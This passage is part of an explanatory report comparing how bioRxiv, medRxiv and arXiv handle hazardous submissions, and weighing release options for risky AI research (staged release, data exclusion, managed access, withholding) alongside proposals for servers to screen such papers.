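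In practice, arXiv and medRxiv may be closer than their rules on removal requests suggest, since both treat posting as permanent but can make exceptions. arXiv's written rules give it broader power to remove papers because they cover any content. medRxiv has removed papers for safety reasons, which gives someone reporting a hazard a precedent to cite. Neither server's rule specifies who would decide on an urgent removal or how quickly.

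| | bioRxiv | medRxiv | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hazard criterion | Health or biosecurity risk, including risks from computational work | Danger to patients or the public, including dual-use research of concern | None, but may decline anything |
| Who decides | Staff and a volunteer scientist; senior staff and advisers if in doubt | Staff and a volunteer health professional; senior staff and advisers if in doubt | Volunteer moderators and staff |
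| Usual time | 1–2 days (2022) | 2–4 days | No set time; some papers wait days or weeks |
| Route for refused papers | Revise, appeal or go to a journal first | Revise, appeal or go to a journal first | Appeal; arXiv may require journal acceptance first |
| Removal after posting | Biosecurity is a ground for takedown, according to Sever's 2023 slides | Extremely rare, for legal or safety reasons | Considers requests only over licence rights; reserves the power to remove anything |

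## Choosing how to release hazardous AI research

An AI paper often comes with code, training data and model weights, the numbers set during training. Authors can release each part on different terms. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello (2026) explain that someone with the code and the weights has the working model, while someone with the code and the training data can build an equivalent, given enough skill and computing power. The code alone may be enough for other researchers to judge whether a method is new.

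Preprint servers mainly check the manuscript, so most of these decisions fall to the authors.

### Publishing everything

The most open choice is to post the paper, code, data and weights without conditions. Smith and Sandbrink give the example of a machine-learning model for engineering an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to penicillin and related antibiotics. Its developers shared it openly and reported that their method would work for other proteins with little laboratory testing. Smith and Sandbrink warn that if the developers were right, someone might use the method to create bacteria that resist even last-resort drugs.

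Full publication lets other teams rerun the work, find its errors and build on it without asking permission. Most AI research has little potential for misuse, so there is no good reason to restrict it. But authors cannot undo full publication. Other people will probably keep copies of an open model, and a skilled user can remove its built-in safeguards. Nobody can recall data from the open web either, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out.

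### Releasing in steps

Staged release means publishing in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse. The best-known case is OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) and held back the larger ones. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

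OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) gives the reasons for the delay. The company feared that people would use the larger models to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. Between releases, it studied the risks with outside partners. In August, OpenAI said malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could still change its plan to release the largest one.

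In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no instances of either, and it admitted that it could not know about every threat. Delaying the release of the full model may have helped, but it is just as possible that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

Several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019 without waiting for OpenAI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One announced that he would release his version in deliberate defiance of the company. Leaks can cut a delay even shorter. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by letting people use it on hosted computers. It planned to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

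A delay also achieves little if nobody acts during it. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, argue that developers should give outside experts early access to strengthen defences before release. For a biological model, those experts might update the checks on DNA orders or validate a diagnostic test. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the US government up to 30 days' access to some advanced models before release, for cybersecurity purposes. The researchers consider 30 days a poor guide for biology, where assessing a model may take months. They would end the delay when a specific task is finished, such as an audit or a screening update.

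An academic team could stage a release on a smaller scale by posting the paper first and the weights later. It would need to decide in advance what had to happen before it released the weights.

### Leaving out dangerous data

Developers can also try to make the model itself safer. Evo 2 is a genome model built by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, with Nvidia and several universities. The team trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life and posted a paper about it on bioRxiv in February 2025. They made the model fully open, but excluded from its training data viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi.

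Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that the omission weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. When the team tested whether it could generate proteins from disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random". Researchers could still use the model for almost everything else. They have downloaded it more than 100,000 times from the model-hosting site Hugging Face and applied it to Alzheimer's risk and the genetics of farm animals. After extra training on viruses that infect only bacteria, the model also produced designs for new ones, and 16 of the 285 designs the team tested worked.

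However, the protection is partial. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that later training restored some of the ability Evo 2 had lost.

The developers also had to decide for themselves what to omit. In The New York Times (2026), Moritz Hanke, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, praised their caution and said that "they don't get any guidance from anywhere".

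### An open paper with controlled data and code

Under managed access, anyone can read the paper, but only users who have passed a check can get its most sensitive parts. Microsoft researchers did this in October 2025 with a paper in *Science* on AI-designed proteins and the screening of DNA orders.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement. Researchers apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, and state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The data and code are divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software, and approved users sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can declassify material if the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer run the scheme. Microsoft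 gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme.

Few university laboratories could afford that. One small organisation in Carter and Butchello's case studies was considering a similar arrangement and expected to spend staff time on every applicant and possibly pay legal fees for the agreements. Controlled access could also help researchers hide fabricated or badly documented data. Smith and Sandbrink warn that such researchers might invent a security concern to avoid sharing their data, and suggest giving peer reviewers access so that someone outside the team can check the work.

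Carter and Butchello's framework is meant to help developers decide which tools need this treatment. It has four risk levels and distinguishes between handing over the full model and offering it through an application programming interface (API), which lets people send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer can watch for suspicious use through an API, so user checks can be lighter.

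| Risk level | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | General protein or genome model with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
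| 4: high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

At level 2, the developer could simply confirm an email address and an institution. At level 4, the developer might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows about the project. Evo 2 resembles the example at level 2, so under this framework people might have had to register before downloading it.

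The levels are rough, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established way to rate these tools and that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment. The hypothetical model from the previous section, which predicts how bird flu could evade antibodies, is hard to rate. Its subject suggests level 4, but the team used public data and did no experiments, which suggests a lower level. Either way, the team could post its manuscript and offer the model through an API to researchers who identify themselves.

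Bloomfield and colleagues would start earlier, with the data. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

- BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions.
- BDL-1 covers data from which a model could learn the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.
- BDL-2 covers certain properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the range of species they infect.
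- BDL-3 covers properties such as transmissibility and immune evasion in viruses likely to infect people.
- BDL-4 covers variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than the known natural forms.

For the top two levels, the data would stay inside a secure computing facility, and researchers would send in their code and receive only results that had passed a check. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on biological data in general, though Axios reported that they had endorsed this framework.

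The proposal assumes that a model can't gain a particular ability without the matching kind of data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already predict how well a virus will fare from genetic sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if this proved common. Their rules would also apply only to new data, so they would not have affected the invented bird flu model, whose data were already public.

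*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that controls on data could slow the response to a new disease. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That would have helped for most of the COVID-19 pandemic, but perhaps not in the first weeks, when officials were still working out whether the outbreak was significant.

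### Withholding

A developer can also keep the model private. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, calls this the first such step by a major laboratory since GPT-2. About 50 partners could still use the model to look for flaws that needed fixing, and they found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Benjamin Trump and colleagues.

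Even this limited sharing was hard to control. Teran mentions reports of unauthorised access within days of the announcement. Complete secrecy would have lowered that risk, but it would also have left those flaws for someone else to find.

Secrecy also does not stop other people from making the same discovery, as the GPT-2 replications showed, and it makes it harder for outsiders to know what AI can do. Teran notes that some companies give no outsiders access to their latest biological models, which may prevent some misuse but leaves regulators with less information. University researchers also get no credit for work they withhold. Withholding research makes most sense when it would help an attacker much more than a defender and nobody else is close to repeating it.

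### Should servers screen AI papers?

Authors make all these choices themselves, and some will choose badly or never consider the question. A server could catch some of those cases before posting the papers.

Besides declarations from authors, Smith and Sandbrink propose that if one server flags a paper as potentially dangerous, the others agree not to post it until it has been through appropriate peer review. There are far fewer major preprint servers than journals, so a handful of organisations could make this work. Sever has reportedly said that the servers are already in contact, but this falls short of an agreement to hold papers that another server has flagged.

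Such an agreement would stop the invented bird flu paper from going up on arXiv after bioRxiv refused it, but it would also spread one server's mistakes to the others. If the agreement had existed in 2020 and covered every kind of public health concern, arXiv would have had to hold the COVID-19 treatment paper that bioRxiv refused. The servers would do better to limit the agreement to misuse, and to send flagged papers to reviewers who understand security.

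The case for screening depends on whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that the answer differs between fields. It depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and partly on whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway. A software company may be able to send out a fix in days, for example, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. AI researchers had borrowed many of their ideas about openness from computer security, where publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because the software's maker can fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research.

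In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, recommended that researchers discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, and that conferences and journals set up a separate review process for risky papers. Preprints appear before both that process and ordinary peer review.

Opponents of screening can fairly object that there is no agreed list of AI hazards. Hanke told The New York Times that even within biology, there is no consensus on how to judge a virus designed by AI. A server could still start with the clearest cases. Carter and Butchello list eight types of biological tool and how someone might misuse each, and openRxiv has already committed bioRxiv and medRxiv to screening computational work. This answers the objection for biological AI, but it does not help a moderator decide whether a paper on hacking tools or persuasive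 chatbots is too dangerous to post.

Authors can post elsewhere, so no server can stop a determined one. But many people who write hazardous papers are probably careless rather than determined, and might accept a sensible request. The server could ask them to put the model weights behind a registration page, which Hugging Face already allows, and then post the manuscript as usual. Smith and Sandbrink think funders and institutions would have to push researchers towards servers with proper checks.

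Some worry that screening would draw attention to dangerous work, because attackers might learn from a public refusal where to look. Smith and Sandbrink raise a similar concern about publishing reviewers' reports on risky research. Servers could keep individual decisions confidential and publish only yearly totals. Outsiders would then know how often a server intervened, but not whether its decisions were fair, so authors would need a way to appeal.

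The objection that secrecy favours large laboratories is harder to answer. A company can develop a powerful model in private and never submit a paper, while a university group that wants to publish has to satisfy the screeners. Managed access can also be unfair. Carter and Butchello found that tests of a user's legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, especially in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and note that an API can widen access because users don't need powerful computers of their own. However, an API helps people who want to use a model more than those who want to study how it works.

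Screening would also add to the workload of arXiv's volunteers, who already struggle to keep up. For example, if a first filter flagged 1% of submissions, roughly the share of bioRxiv preprints that Sharma and colleagues' method would flag, arXiv would have had to check about 400 of the 40,363 submissions it received in September 2026. At 20 minutes each, the checks would have taken about 135 hours that month, a little less than one full-time job.

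The true figure could be very different, because a rate from biology may not apply to a server for physics, mathematics and computer science. If the filter flagged 5%, the work would take about 670 hours a month, or four or five full-time staff. Twenty minutes would also be far too short for a hard case. Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about what to release from one paper. arXiv would need to pay specialists for this rather than give its volunteers more work. Smith and Sandbrink suggest that funders interested in biosecurity could pay for such expertise.
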